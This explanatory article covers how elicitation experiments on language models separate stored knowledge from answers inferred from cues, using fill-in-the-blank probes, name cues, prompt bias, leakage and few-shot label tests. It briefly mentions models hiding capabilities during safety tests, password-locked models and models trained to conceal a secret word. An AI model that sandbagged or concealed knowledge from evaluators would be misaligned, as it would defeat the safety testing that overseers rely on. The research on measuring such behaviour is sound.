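# Separating stored knowledge from in-context inference in elicitation experiments on language models

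## What it means for a model to have known the answer already

A large language model learns facts as it is trained to predict text, but it does not state all of them when asked. It may refuse, answer wrongly, or fail to give a fact that it would give if the question were worded differently. Elicitation experiments try to bring out such knowledge by rephrasing the question, adding examples, training the model further, or examining the numbers it computes internally. Researchers may want to know whether a model is hiding a capability during a safety test, or whether a developer's attempt to delete hazardous knowledge succeeded.

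A method that brings out an answer can also supply it. Suppose an experimenter asks a model which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, and the model wrongly answers London. The experimenter then asks which capital on the Seine hosted the 1900 Olympics, the model answers Paris, and the experimenter concludes that it had known all along. It may have, but a model with no information about the 1900 Olympics could give the same answer from geography alone, because Paris is the only capital on the Seine.

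According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), a model most commonly counts as knowing something if it correctly answers the matching question. This definition doesn't distinguish recalled answers from ones the model worked out. Asking the question in several different ways helps somewhat. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) notes that a model can complete one sentence correctly and get an equivalent sentence wrong, and *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly counts a fact as known only if the model reproduces it consistently. But if every version of the question contains the same clue, such as a mention of the Seine, a model can infer the same answer each time without having known it already.

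### Terms

Stored knowledge is information that a model holds in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before it reads the prompt. Most papers call this "parametric knowledge". *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes it as knowledge that models acquire in training and embed in their weights.

In-context inference is deriving an answer from material in the prompt instead of recalling it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "inference" more broadly, as the process by which an AI generates outputs from an input. A model that recalls a stored fact is doing inference in this broader sense, but not in-context inference.

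Elicitation is any method meant to bring out knowledge that a model has but does not state by default. A cue is anything in the prompt, the examples, the answer options or the wording of the question that makes the right answer easier to guess. For example, the phrase "capital on the Seine" is a cue for Paris.

The vocabulary for prompting comes largely from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction or question without worked examples. Few-shot prompting includes some worked examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 in that paper's experiments, and doesn't change the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on additional data. The base model is the model after its initial training on a large body of text and before any fine-tuning. Worked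 examples are gone once the prompt is gone, but fine-tuning can leave new facts in the model, so an experimenter who fine-tunes a model to draw out a fact may have taught it that fact.

Some experiments examine a model's activations instead of its answers. Activations are the vectors of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), early probes tested for properties such as syntactic category or sentence length. Later probes test whether a statement is true, or which of several answers is right.

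Chance level is the expected score from uniform random guessing, which is 25% on four-option questions. A model can score above this without knowing the answers, so it is safer to measure the baseline than to assume it. One reason is that researchers may try several prompts and report only the best result. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculate that on a test of 100 two-option questions, the best of ten random guessers will score 57.5% on average. Other features of a test, such as implausible wrong options, can also let a model beat uniform guessing without knowing the answer. When Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, probed models on four-option questions they did not know, the probe still scored between 28% and 40%.

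### Four routes that bypass recall

A model can answer a question correctly without recalling the relevant fact. Most obviously, a passage, an instruction or an earlier turn of the conversation in the prompt may state the answer, or imply it closely enough that a competent reader could work it out.

Worked examples that don't contain the answer still show a model what kind of answer the experimenter expects and how often each answer occurs. If nine of ten examples in a yes-or-no task have the answer "yes", and the test questions follow the same proportion, a model can score 90% by always saying yes. Examples can also show a rule that happens to solve the test question. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a task from its examples or recognises one it met in training.

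A model can also get the answer from the question's wording or its answer options. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, removed test items in which the subject resembled the answer. Someone who knows nothing about Princeton University Press could still guess that it is in Princeton. Similarly, a model that can rule out three of four answer options doesn't need to know that the fourth is correct. Even the first token of the answer can be enough (a token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one). Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, give models only this cue, and point out that someone who hears that the 1900 host city starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. They therefore call an error that such a cue corrects "cue-recoverable", and treat whether the model had stored the fact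 as a separate question.

Lastly, the right answer can come from the reader, meaning whatever interprets the model's replies or activations for the experimenter. An auditor is a second language model that draws conclusions from the first one's replies. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, for example, a 2025 paper on models that hide a secret word, an auditor guesses the word from a single prompt and reply. A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words or answers questions about them. Both have stored knowledge of their own, and a capable reader can turn a vague hint into a right answer that the target model never held in that form. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe, though much simpler, can also learn to do the task itself.

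### The two-by-two comparison

The natural check is to remove the suspected cue and ask again. This can show that the cue matters, but not whether it helped the model retrieve stored knowledge or gave the answer away. Distinguishing the two requires a reference model that lacks the knowledge and gets exactly the same input. Testing both models with and without the cue gives four scores. The scores below are invented and assume a test with four answer options.

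| | Without the cue | With the cue | Gain from the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 45% | 80% | 35 points |
| Reference model | 25% | 50% | 25 points |
| Target minus reference | 20 points | 30 points | 10 points |

Only part of the target's 55-point lead over chance with the cue can be credited to stored knowledge. Without the cue, the target scores 45% and the reference model scores 25%, which is chance. That 20-point difference is the stored knowledge visible without help. The cue raises the reference model's score from 25% to 50%, and since that model lacks the knowledge, those 25 points measure the cue's own contribution. Subtracting chance, the visible knowledge and the cue's contribution from the target's full score leaves a remainder of 80 − 25 − 20 − 25 = 10 points.

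The remainder may be knowledge that the cue unlocked. The target model might associate the 1900 Olympics with Paris, but too weakly to answer Paris instead of London unless the cue mentions the Seine. The reference model has no such association. A control by Sok and colleagues suggests that this kind of unlocking is at least plausible. Four models continued a correct first token more confidently than a comparable wrong one on 60 to 67% of questions, whereas a cue that carried only information should give about 50%.

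Still, a positive remainder does not prove unlocking, partly because it may be noise. The remainder is calculated from four measured scores, so it includes the error in all four. With 100 independent questions in each cell, its standard error in this example is about 9 points, nearly as large as the remainder. The experimenter would need roughly 340 questions per cell for a 10-point remainder to be two standard errors above zero.

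Ceiling effects are harder to fix with more data. A target that already scores 90% without the cue can gain at most 10 points, so even a perfect score with the cue would leave a remainder of 100 − 90 − 50 + 25 = −15, however much the cue unlocked. Real models show the same compression. When Sok and colleagues supplied the first token, the smallest model of each family gained roughly 15 to 25 points and the largest only 10 to 13. Yet the cue corrected between 40 and 50% of errors in 13 of their 16 models. Whether the cue helps large models less therefore depends on whether the gain is measured in points or as the share of errors corrected.

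The invented example has this problem too. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, a score of 45% with four options means that the target knows about 27% of the answers and gets a quarter of the rest by luck. If the cue helps it with the unknown questions as much as it helps the reference model, it gets half of those right, and its score with the cue should be about 63%. The same four scores then leave a remainder of 17 points, instead of the 10 found by simple subtraction. Simple subtraction is valid only if the contributions add up, and there is no general reason why they should.

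The reference model may also reason less well than the target. If an equally capable reference model would have reached 60% with the cue, the remainder is 80 − 45 − 60 + 25 = 0, and the apparent unlocking was only better guessing. The best reference is therefore the same model without the knowledge, such as a copy saved just before it was trained on the fact. Even that copy may differ in other ways, because the extra training can change how a model follows instructions or how willing it is to guess.

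### Where recall and inference run together

Stored knowledge and in-context inference overlap, although the comparison treats them as separate. Nearly every inference from a prompt relies on something the model learned earlier. Inferring Paris from a mention of the Seine, for example, requires no knowledge of the Olympics, but it does require stored geography. The reference model therefore needs to lack only the particular fact under test, and the experimenters have to decide what counts as part of that fact.

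Recall can look like inference as well. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that models which write out related facts before answering recover answers they otherwise almost never reach, partly because those facts prime the right answer. The output alone often doesn't show whether a model remembered an answer or reasoned its way there. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024), Tao, Hiatt and colleagues gave nine models sets of facts about a topic and sorted each sentence of the replies by whether the supplied facts implied it. With the longer sets, about 30% of the sentences went beyond the supplied facts and were counted as stored knowledge. The other 70% were counted as coming from the prompt, although the models could write much the same things with no facts supplied.

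Removing cues may also make a question unclear. Brown and colleagues call zero-shot prompting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because an instruction may not make clear what form the answer should take. Tighidet and colleagues had this problem with the unfinished sentence "Napoleon passed away in", which a model can complete correctly with a place (Longwood) or a year (1821). They added a short description of the expected answer and one worked example. Without those, a model that wrote "1821" would be scored as not knowing where Napoleon died.

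This leads to the opposite error from the one in the Olympics example, where the experimenter credited the model with knowledge that it may have inferred. The experimenter now concludes that the model lacks knowledge that the question failed to trigger, and the evidence suggests that this happens often. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses separate standards for encoding a fact and knowing it. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. It knows the fact only if it can answer all four plain questions about it. By these standards GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34% of the facts directly. Letting the models reason first cut those failures to 11 or 12%.

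The supplied text is itself a cue, so the high encoding figures could be subject to the first error. To keep inference out, Calderon and colleagues chose facts that they judged impossible to guess from the text and barred the models from reasoning. Gemma3 1B, the smallest model they tested, failed to encode 85% of the facts when given the same text, which suggests that the text doesn't make most answers obvious. But a model that small is weak at reasoning, so it is a poor reference for what GPT-5 could infer.

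Changing the format can also hide knowledge. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that models partly store the same fact separately for different tasks, so a model's failure on one kind of question is little evidence that it would fail another. Looking inside the model doesn't remove the difficulty, because a probe that finds nothing is, as *Excess Separability* (2026) puts it, weak evidence of absence. In the invented example, then, the 20 points that the target scores without help are best read as a minimum. If the reference model is a fair comparison, the target's lead with the cue puts the figure nearer 30, and a different cue might raise it again.

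## Fill-in-the-blank fact tests and what the prompt gave away

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the first large attempts to measure stored knowledge. Its test, LAMA, gives a model a sentence with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in …", and counts the model as knowing the fact if its top prediction is "Florence". The best-performing model was BERT, released by Google in 2018, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides of them. BERT is tiny by current standards and doesn't follow instructions, so filling a gap was the natural way to test it. LAMA is dated, but the objections to it apply to any experiment that treats a right answer as proof that the fact is stored.

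The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They cover 41 relations, such as place of birth or manufacturer, each with one hand-written sentence. The larger version of BERT, choosing from about 21,000 words, got 32.3% right. Petroni and colleagues treated these scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, because a better-worded sentence might bring out more. They suggested that language models might become an alternative to databases built from text.

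The right baseline is always giving the most frequent answer for each relation, which would score 22.0%, rather than random guessing among 21,000 words, which would score almost nothing. How far BERT beat that baseline depended on the relation. On capital cities it scored 74.5% against a baseline of 1.8%, which is hard to explain without stored facts. On relations such as "shares a border with", where one subject can have several right answers, it scored 24.3% against 22.0%. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might not get its answers for the right reasons, since it could have learned which words tend to occur together.

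### Names that suggest the answer

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The paper compares BERT to a quiz contestant whose first answer seems impressive until the quizmaster remembers that Jean is a typical French name.

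Poerner and colleagues removed such questions in two steps. First they deleted every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as which company makes the Apple Watch. This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. For questions about birthplaces, places of death, nationalities and languages, they then tested BERT on each part of the person's name, using sentences such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: …". If the right answer was among BERT's top three predictions for either part, they deleted the question. The smaller version of BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and to 20.2% after the second.

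The filtered score doesn't measure the share of facts that BERT had stored, because BERT may have known some of the deleted facts as well as being able to guess them, and the surviving questions might be harder. Poerner and colleagues could check the second possibility with a version of BERT they had built, which receives a vector for the person or thing, computed from Wikipedia, instead of the letters of the name. Filtering lowered its score only from 29.1% to 28.2%, so the surviving questions were not harder for every model. But the vectors add facts of their own, so this version's score doesn't measure how much the original BERT knew.

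Name cues remained a problem in tests of models after BERT. Researchers treated 1,209 facts from a later dataset, CounterFact, as known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) judged that 510 of these completions probably relied on shallow cues such as names. They also gave GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models sentences about invented people. Each model produced thousands of confident answers, meaning answers that were among its top three for at least five rewordings of the sentence. Since no model can have stored facts about invented people, consistency across wordings doesn't rule out guessing from a name. They also found that exact recall depended heavily on the models' middle layers, while guesses depended more on late ones.

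Invented names have since become a common way to measure guessing. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) scores how well models recognise real people and their work, and runs the same test on fictional ones. Fictional people score 0.02 or less, partly because the strongest current models mostly decline to answer. Fictional papers score 0.06 because a descriptive title gives away the topic. The study subtracts this 0.06 from the scores of real papers. *SynthWorlds* (2025) deliberately keeps such cues in its invented names. A university may be named after its invented city, so a model can guess its location as easily as in the real world.

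### Prompts that learn the facts

A badly worded prompt can also make a model fail on facts it has stored. LAMA's prompt for citizenship was "X is … citizen", and the smaller BERT scored 0% on it. BERT filled the gap with words like "Danish", but only the name of a country counted as correct. Researchers therefore began to search for better prompts automatically, using other facts of the same kind as training data.

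Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the words around the subject with vectors and adjusted the vectors to make BERT answer correctly on up to 1,000 training facts per relation. They kept BERT's own weights fixed and left the training facts out of the test. This method, OptiPrompt, raised BERT's score from 31.1% to 48.6%. Taken at face value, this means BERT had stored over 50% more facts than LAMA's own sentences revealed.

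That reading assumes that training facts don't help predict test facts, so that learning Dante was born in Florence doesn't help with John Donne's birthplace. Zhong and colleagues found that training facts often do help, because some answers are much more common than others. In the training data, 72% of the facts about continents have the answer "Antarctica". A simple statistical classifier trained only on these facts, without a language model, scored 24.6% on LAMA. It had learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

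Zhong and colleagues tested whether trained prompts exploit such patterns by training prompts on a network with BERT's design but random weights. This baseline has no stored knowledge, so every right answer must come from the prompt's training. The scores below are for a slightly smaller test set.

| | Hand-written prompt | Trained prompt (OptiPrompt) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 30.6% | 50.8% |
| Same network, random weights | not reported, presumably near 0% | 19.9% |

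If the missing score is zero, the two-by-two comparison leaves 50.8 − 30.6 − 19.9 = 0.3 points. By this arithmetic, almost all of the improvement comes from what the prompt learned in training, and none comes from knowledge it unlocked.

The arithmetic is too harsh, because BERT already got some of the most common answers right with the hand-written prompt, leaving the trained prompt fewer to correct. Zhong and colleagues therefore removed every fact that their classifier, or a BERT with random weights or random word vectors, could learn to predict from the training data. On the remaining 23,493 facts, OptiPrompt still raised BERT's score from 24.3% to 33.0%. Some of that gain is probably stored knowledge, though Zhong and colleagues caution that a better learner might have predicted some of these facts too.

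A reference model can also understate what a prompt has learned. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for actual words instead of vectors, scored 0% on the random network, but on the real BERT it found prompts that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six relations. One of these prompts, which included the words "voting", "municipal" and "consecrated", made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. Presumably words can change a network's answers in this way only if the network has learned what they mean, so the random network was a poor reference for this method.

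### What the bare prompt predicts

Ordinary sentences also favour particular answers. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* by hiding the subject along with the answer, so that the larger BERT received only "… was born in …". With no name in the input, BERT's prediction for the second gap reflects the prompt alone. For more than half of the relations, these predictions correlated at above 0.6 with the ones BERT made when the input included the names.

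They also built a second test, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as LAMA, but every answer to a relation is equally common. The five most common answers to each relation cover 48% of LAMA's facts on average and under 8% of WIKI-UNI's. BERT's predictions stayed almost as concentrated, with the five most common covering 58% of the questions in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI, and its accuracy fell from 30.36% to 16.47%.

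Some prompts that appeared better were better only at matching LAMA's answers. When the test was where someone worked, the prompt "X used to work in …" scored 11.01%, while "X was born in …" scored 40.25%, even though it is about a different fact.

Cao and colleagues concluded that earlier scores mostly measured how well a prompt happened to fit the test. That conclusion may be too strong, because BERT may have stored fewer of the facts in WIKI-UNI than of those in LAMA. BERT trained on Wikipedia, and LAMA's facts were matched to Wikipedia text, whereas WIKI-UNI samples Wikidata more widely.

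A more direct measure is the score from always giving the answer that the prompt alone makes most likely. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that this strategy scores 5.23% on LAMA with hand-written prompts and 16.47% with OptiPrompt. The smaller BERT's full scores were 37.1% and 49.4% when it could choose only among answers of the right kind. Constant guessing could therefore account for about a seventh of the score with hand-written prompts and a third with OptiPrompt. The rest may be recall, but it may also include guesses that the subject's name helped to narrow down.

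Prompt bias can also hide knowledge. In a sentence about religious affiliation with the subject hidden, BERT gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%, and it gave the same answer when the subject was Albanians. When Xu and colleagues subtracted the vector BERT computes for the bare prompt from the vector for the full sentence, the answer changed to "Muslim". Across their tests, this correction lowered some scores by up to 16.7 points and raised others by up to 10.

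### What examples and passages added

Cao and colleagues next gave BERT ten worked examples before each question, none with the same answer as the question. Accuracy rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. To see why, they identified the type of answer each relation calls for, such as a city or a religion, and compared how the right answer ranked among candidates of that type with and without the examples. Its rank improved for 33% of questions, stayed the same for 35% and got worse for 31%, much as it would by chance. The examples had helped BERT recognize the type of answer required but had not helped it choose the right answer within that type.

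The gain is still real. On citizenship, accuracy rose by 43 points, and every answer the examples corrected had been of the wrong type. The examples led BERT to name a country, but they didn't supply the right one. BERT could have recalled it as a stored fact or guessed it from the person's name.

Passages are a more obvious source of answers. Following *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020), Cao and colleagues retrieved a passage for each question and placed it before the question. They sorted the questions by whether the passage contained the answer. Where it did, they masked the answer, asked the model to restore it from the rest of the passage, and sorted those questions by whether it succeeded. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with the passage. RoBERTa is a later model of the same type as BERT.

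| Questions | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| All, with the full passage | 30.36 → 41.44 | 23.65 → 31.44 |
| Passage contains the answer | 34.83 → 64.13 | 27.95 → 52.05 |
| Passage lacks the answer | 25.37 → 23.26 | 18.95 → 14.72 |
| All, with the answer masked | 30.36 → 35.66 | 23.65 → 24.44 |
| Answer masked, model restores it | 39.58 → 60.82 | 30.50 → 42.37 |
| Answer masked, model fails to restore it | 28.84 → 35.83 | 22.19 → 22.15 |

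In the first three rows, passages helped only when they contained the answer and did slight harm otherwise. Masking the answer removed about half of BERT's overall gain, and most of the rest came from questions where BERT could restore the missing word. Cao and colleagues call this implicit leakage, because the remaining text conveys the answer without containing it.

But a model can restore a word from memory. If a passage reads "Jobs was from …", a model that has stored the fact can fill in "California" without using the other sentences. Even without a passage, BERT did better on these questions than on the others (39.58% against 28.84%), which would be expected if it had stored more of the answers. Some of the 21-point gain may therefore be recall that the passage triggered.

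The 7-point gain on the remaining questions, from 28.84% to 35.83%, is also hard to interpret. The passage may have helped BERT produce facts it had stored but could not otherwise produce. It may instead have contained clues too weak to restore the exact word but strong enough to change a borderline answer. It may also have only indicated the right type of answer, as the examples did. RoBERTa gained nothing on such questions, so the effect may not be general.

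The design lacks a reference model that can read the same masked passages but has not stored the facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a possible candidate, a model trained from scratch on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events. It should read normally while having stored few facts about named things. However, its questions and passages need the same placeholders, so it would lose the name cues along with the stored facts, and comparing it with BERT could not separate the effects of the two.

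### Words that have nothing to do with the question

A word in the prompt can make an answer more likely without implying it. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) showed this early on by taking LAMA questions that BERT answered correctly and putting a wrong word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can …". Newer models have a similar weakness, which Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. Given the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver".

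To measure semantic leakage, researchers gave each model pairs of prompts, such as "His favorite food is" with and without "He likes koalas" in front, and checked which output was closer in meaning to the added concept, in this case "koalas". Without leakage, each output should be closer half the time. Across 13 models, the output from the prompt with the added sentence was closer in 67 to 78% of cases by one standard similarity measure. Instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base versions. According to *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), the follow-up study *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) found that larger models leak more.

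Models leak even when the prompt describes two different people. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. The presence of a word is evidently enough to cause leakage, so the models aren't just exaggerating a reasonable inference about one person, such as that someone who likes yellow is slightly more likely to drive a school bus.

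In elicitation experiments, a cue therefore can't be dismissed just because it gives no logical support to the answer. A weak clue in one of Cao and colleagues' masked passages could have influenced the model in this way. A reference model should detect the effect if it has learned the same associations between words. It is less clear how much leakage affects answers to factual questions. When the question is about a person's favourite food, the model has no stored answer to compete with the stray word, but a firmly stored fact may be much harder to override.

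### When memory passes for reading

The reverse mistake is to credit a model with reading when it was remembering. Reading tests supply a passage and a question, and the answer is supposed to come from the passage. *LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) checked this by deleting the passage. This is a form of context ablation, which means removing a whole part of the input to see how well the model still performs. Without the passages, GPT-4o still gave the exact answer to 41% of questions in HotpotQA, 35% in 2WikiMQA and 27% in MuSiQue. With them, it scored 69% on HotpotQA and 72% on 2WikiMQA, so it could have reached roughly half of those scores without reading the passages.

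Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that models memorised the benchmarks. However, a model that had learned the same facts elsewhere would get the same result, and any clues in the question remain after the passage is deleted. The distinction hardly matters for a reading test, because in each case the model answers without using the passage, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to count the remaining score as stored knowledge.

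Fang and colleagues' other two tests are weaker. In one, they rewrote questions to contradict the originals, left the passages unchanged, and counted how often models still gave the original answer. Claude 3 Haiku did so for 40% of HotpotQA questions, but it may have copied the answer from the passage, which still contained it. In the other, they reworded questions without changing the meaning, expecting a model that relied on memory to do worse. Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50% on 2WikiMQA, as expected, but Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80%. They counted a question as leaked if it failed any one of the three tests, and rewrote between 61% and 81% of each benchmark so that the passages contradict what models have memorized.

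Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, ran a better-controlled test on three current models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave them the names of 995 public figures, and asked the models to label details such as occupation using only the text. They repeated each text with up to four control names, including an invented one, a near-misspelling, and names that shared only the figure's first name or surname. This design needs no separate reference model because each model is given the same text with a familiar and an unfamiliar name. The partly matching names show how much a model could infer from the name alone.

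When the text contradicted the models' stored facts about the famous person, none of them ever gave the remembered label. When the text omitted the detail, the only correct label was "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's real occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it gave the same label to an invented name. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. It appeared only for people the model recognised and vanished when Wang and Song masked the names. Of the labels that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied from memory, 98.6% were true of the famous person, so anyone checking them against an encyclopedia would have marked them correct.

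## Whether worked examples teach a task or call up one already learned

Few-shot examples may raise a model's score in any of three ways. They may show what form the answer should take, as Cao and colleagues' examples did for BERT. They may indicate which of the tasks the model learned in training it should perform. Or they may contain the information needed to answer, in which case the higher score is not evidence of stored knowledge.

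*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) counts a model as having an ability if some prompt brings it out without effectively providing it. To test whether a model can translate French words, an experimenter may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste in a French-English dictionary. Worked examples fall somewhere between these two cases. To find out where, researchers have mostly changed the answers given in the examples, called labels, and checked whether the model's own answers change too.

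### Five reviews labelled four ways

Suppose the task is to judge whether restaurant reviews are positive or negative. The prompt contains five labelled reviews, followed by the unlabelled review "The dessert was perfect."

| Review in the prompt | True | Random | Flipped | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We waited an hour for a table. | negative | positive | positive | foo |
| The staff were lovely. | positive | positive | negative | bar |
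| My steak was burnt. | negative | negative | positive | foo |
| Best lunch I've had all year. | positive | negative | negative | bar |
| Never again. | negative | negative | positive | foo |

A model that only recognises the task identifies it from the reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", then applies the judgement it learned in training. It labels a favourable review "positive" whether the labels in the examples are true, random or flipped. With abstract labels such as "bar", it has to guess, because nothing it learned in training connects a favourable review with that word.

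For an input whose true label is "positive", a model that learns only from the example pairs answers "positive" when the examples have true labels, "negative" when the labels are flipped, and "bar" when they are replaced with abstract ones. When the labels are random, it can only guess, because they follow no rule.

One answer could be luck, so researchers compare scores over many test reviews. For a model that scores 90% with true labels, the two extremes would look like this:

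| Labels in the examples | Model only recognises the task | Model only learns from the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True | 90% | 90% |
| Random | 90% | about 50% |
| Flipped | 90% | 10% |
| Abstract | about 50% | 90% |

True labels, which experimenters normally use, are the only ones that don't distinguish these models. Real models partly learn the task from the examples and partly recall it, which makes intermediate scores harder to interpret. Random labels don't remove all the information, because with two possible answers about half of the labels are right by chance, as three of the five are here. Flipped labels are all wrong but consistent, so a low score shows that the model followed the examples over what it had already learned. It doesn't show how much the model would have relied on the examples if their labels had been true.

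### From random labels to flipped ones

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how random labels in the prompt's examples affect six models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion). They got answers from each model in two ways and used 26 datasets covering sentiment, paraphrase, hate speech and multiple-choice questions. With 16 examples in the prompt, replacing the true labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

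The examples still helped, so Min and colleagues changed other parts of them. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered most scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. Evidently the examples worked mainly by showing what sort of text to expect and which answers were available. This favours elicitation, because it means the models already had the ability and the examples only called it up.

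However, several of the models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with true labels. If correctly labeled examples don't improve a model's performance, randomizing the labels removes no benefit, which would make the average drop in performance look small.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the two processes task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, a model uses the texts and labels in the examples but not how they are paired. In task learning, it learns a new pairing from the examples. They used random labels to measure recognition and abstract labels to measure learning, on 16 classification datasets and three model families (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT). For the abstract labels, they also removed the instructions and reassigned the symbols for every prompt, since models already associate "0" with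 "negative".

With random labels and eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing, and larger models and more examples barely improved on that. With abstract labels, small models mostly did worse than with random labels, but the largest models given 32 examples did much better. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with true ones. Min and colleagues' result therefore seems to describe small models and prompts with few examples best.

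In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the examples to contradict what the models had already learned. They gave each model 16 examples per class and averaged its scores over six two-answer datasets. The score of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with true labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. If it had followed the flipped labels completely, reversing every answer, it would have scored about 10%. The scores of the original GPT-3 models, including the largest, never fell significantly below 50%.

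Instruction tuning apparently made the models better at learning new labels but also more reliant on the meanings of familiar ones. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM, beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. With flipped labels, PaLM fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM never dropped below chance. Text-davinci-002 shows that this reliance on familiar meanings isn't universal. The same prompt may therefore call up a learned task in one model and teach another model a new rule.

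### Recognition and learning in newer models

Later work weakened the link between size and task learning. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven models of about a billion parameters on tasks such as sentiment and hate speech. Contrary to Min and colleagues' finding, the models' scores varied considerably with the share of correct labels. When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels and scored the models against the flipped answers, all seven learned the new rule to some extent. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) had already found that flipped labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models perform significantly worse.

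A model can follow flipped labels to some extent without adopting the flipped rule. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight examples from SST-2, a set of film reviews. The model scored 92.5% with true labels and 47.4% with flipped ones, so flipping the labels changed its answers but didn't reliably reverse them. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override what labels mean, but the main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so it would be zero for any model.

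In the same study, wrong labels helped on one task. When asked whether two questions were duplicates, the model scored 40.6% with no examples, 78.4% with true labels and 71.6% with every label flipped. The flipped labels still produced about four-fifths of the gain, so most of it can't have come from correct answers in the prompt.

Abstract labels have a weakness too. The example texts remain readable, so a model can still recognise them as reviews and guess that it should sort them by sentiment. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) therefore altered the texts and kept the true labels. In one version, they replaced every occurrence of a chosen word with the same unrelated word, such as "apple" for "school". In the other, they picked a new replacement at each occurrence, so there was no consistent substitution to learn. Any advantage for the consistent version should come from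 learning the substitutions from the prompt.

With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified Amazon reviews with 72.3% accuracy in the consistent version and 64.7% in the inconsistent one. With 50 examples, the scores were 82.6% and 72.5%. Accuracy was higher in the consistent version for 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, by at most 9.5 points, and the gap was no larger for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The models evidently learned from the examples, but much of their accuracy probably still came from the words left unchanged.

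Researchers have also looked for the two processes inside models. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning rely on different attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters use labels such as "foo" and "bar". At each label in the examples, some heads record the class of the preceding sentence, such as complaint or compliment. When the model reaches the test sentence, other heads find the labels that followed sentences of the same class and copy them into the answer.

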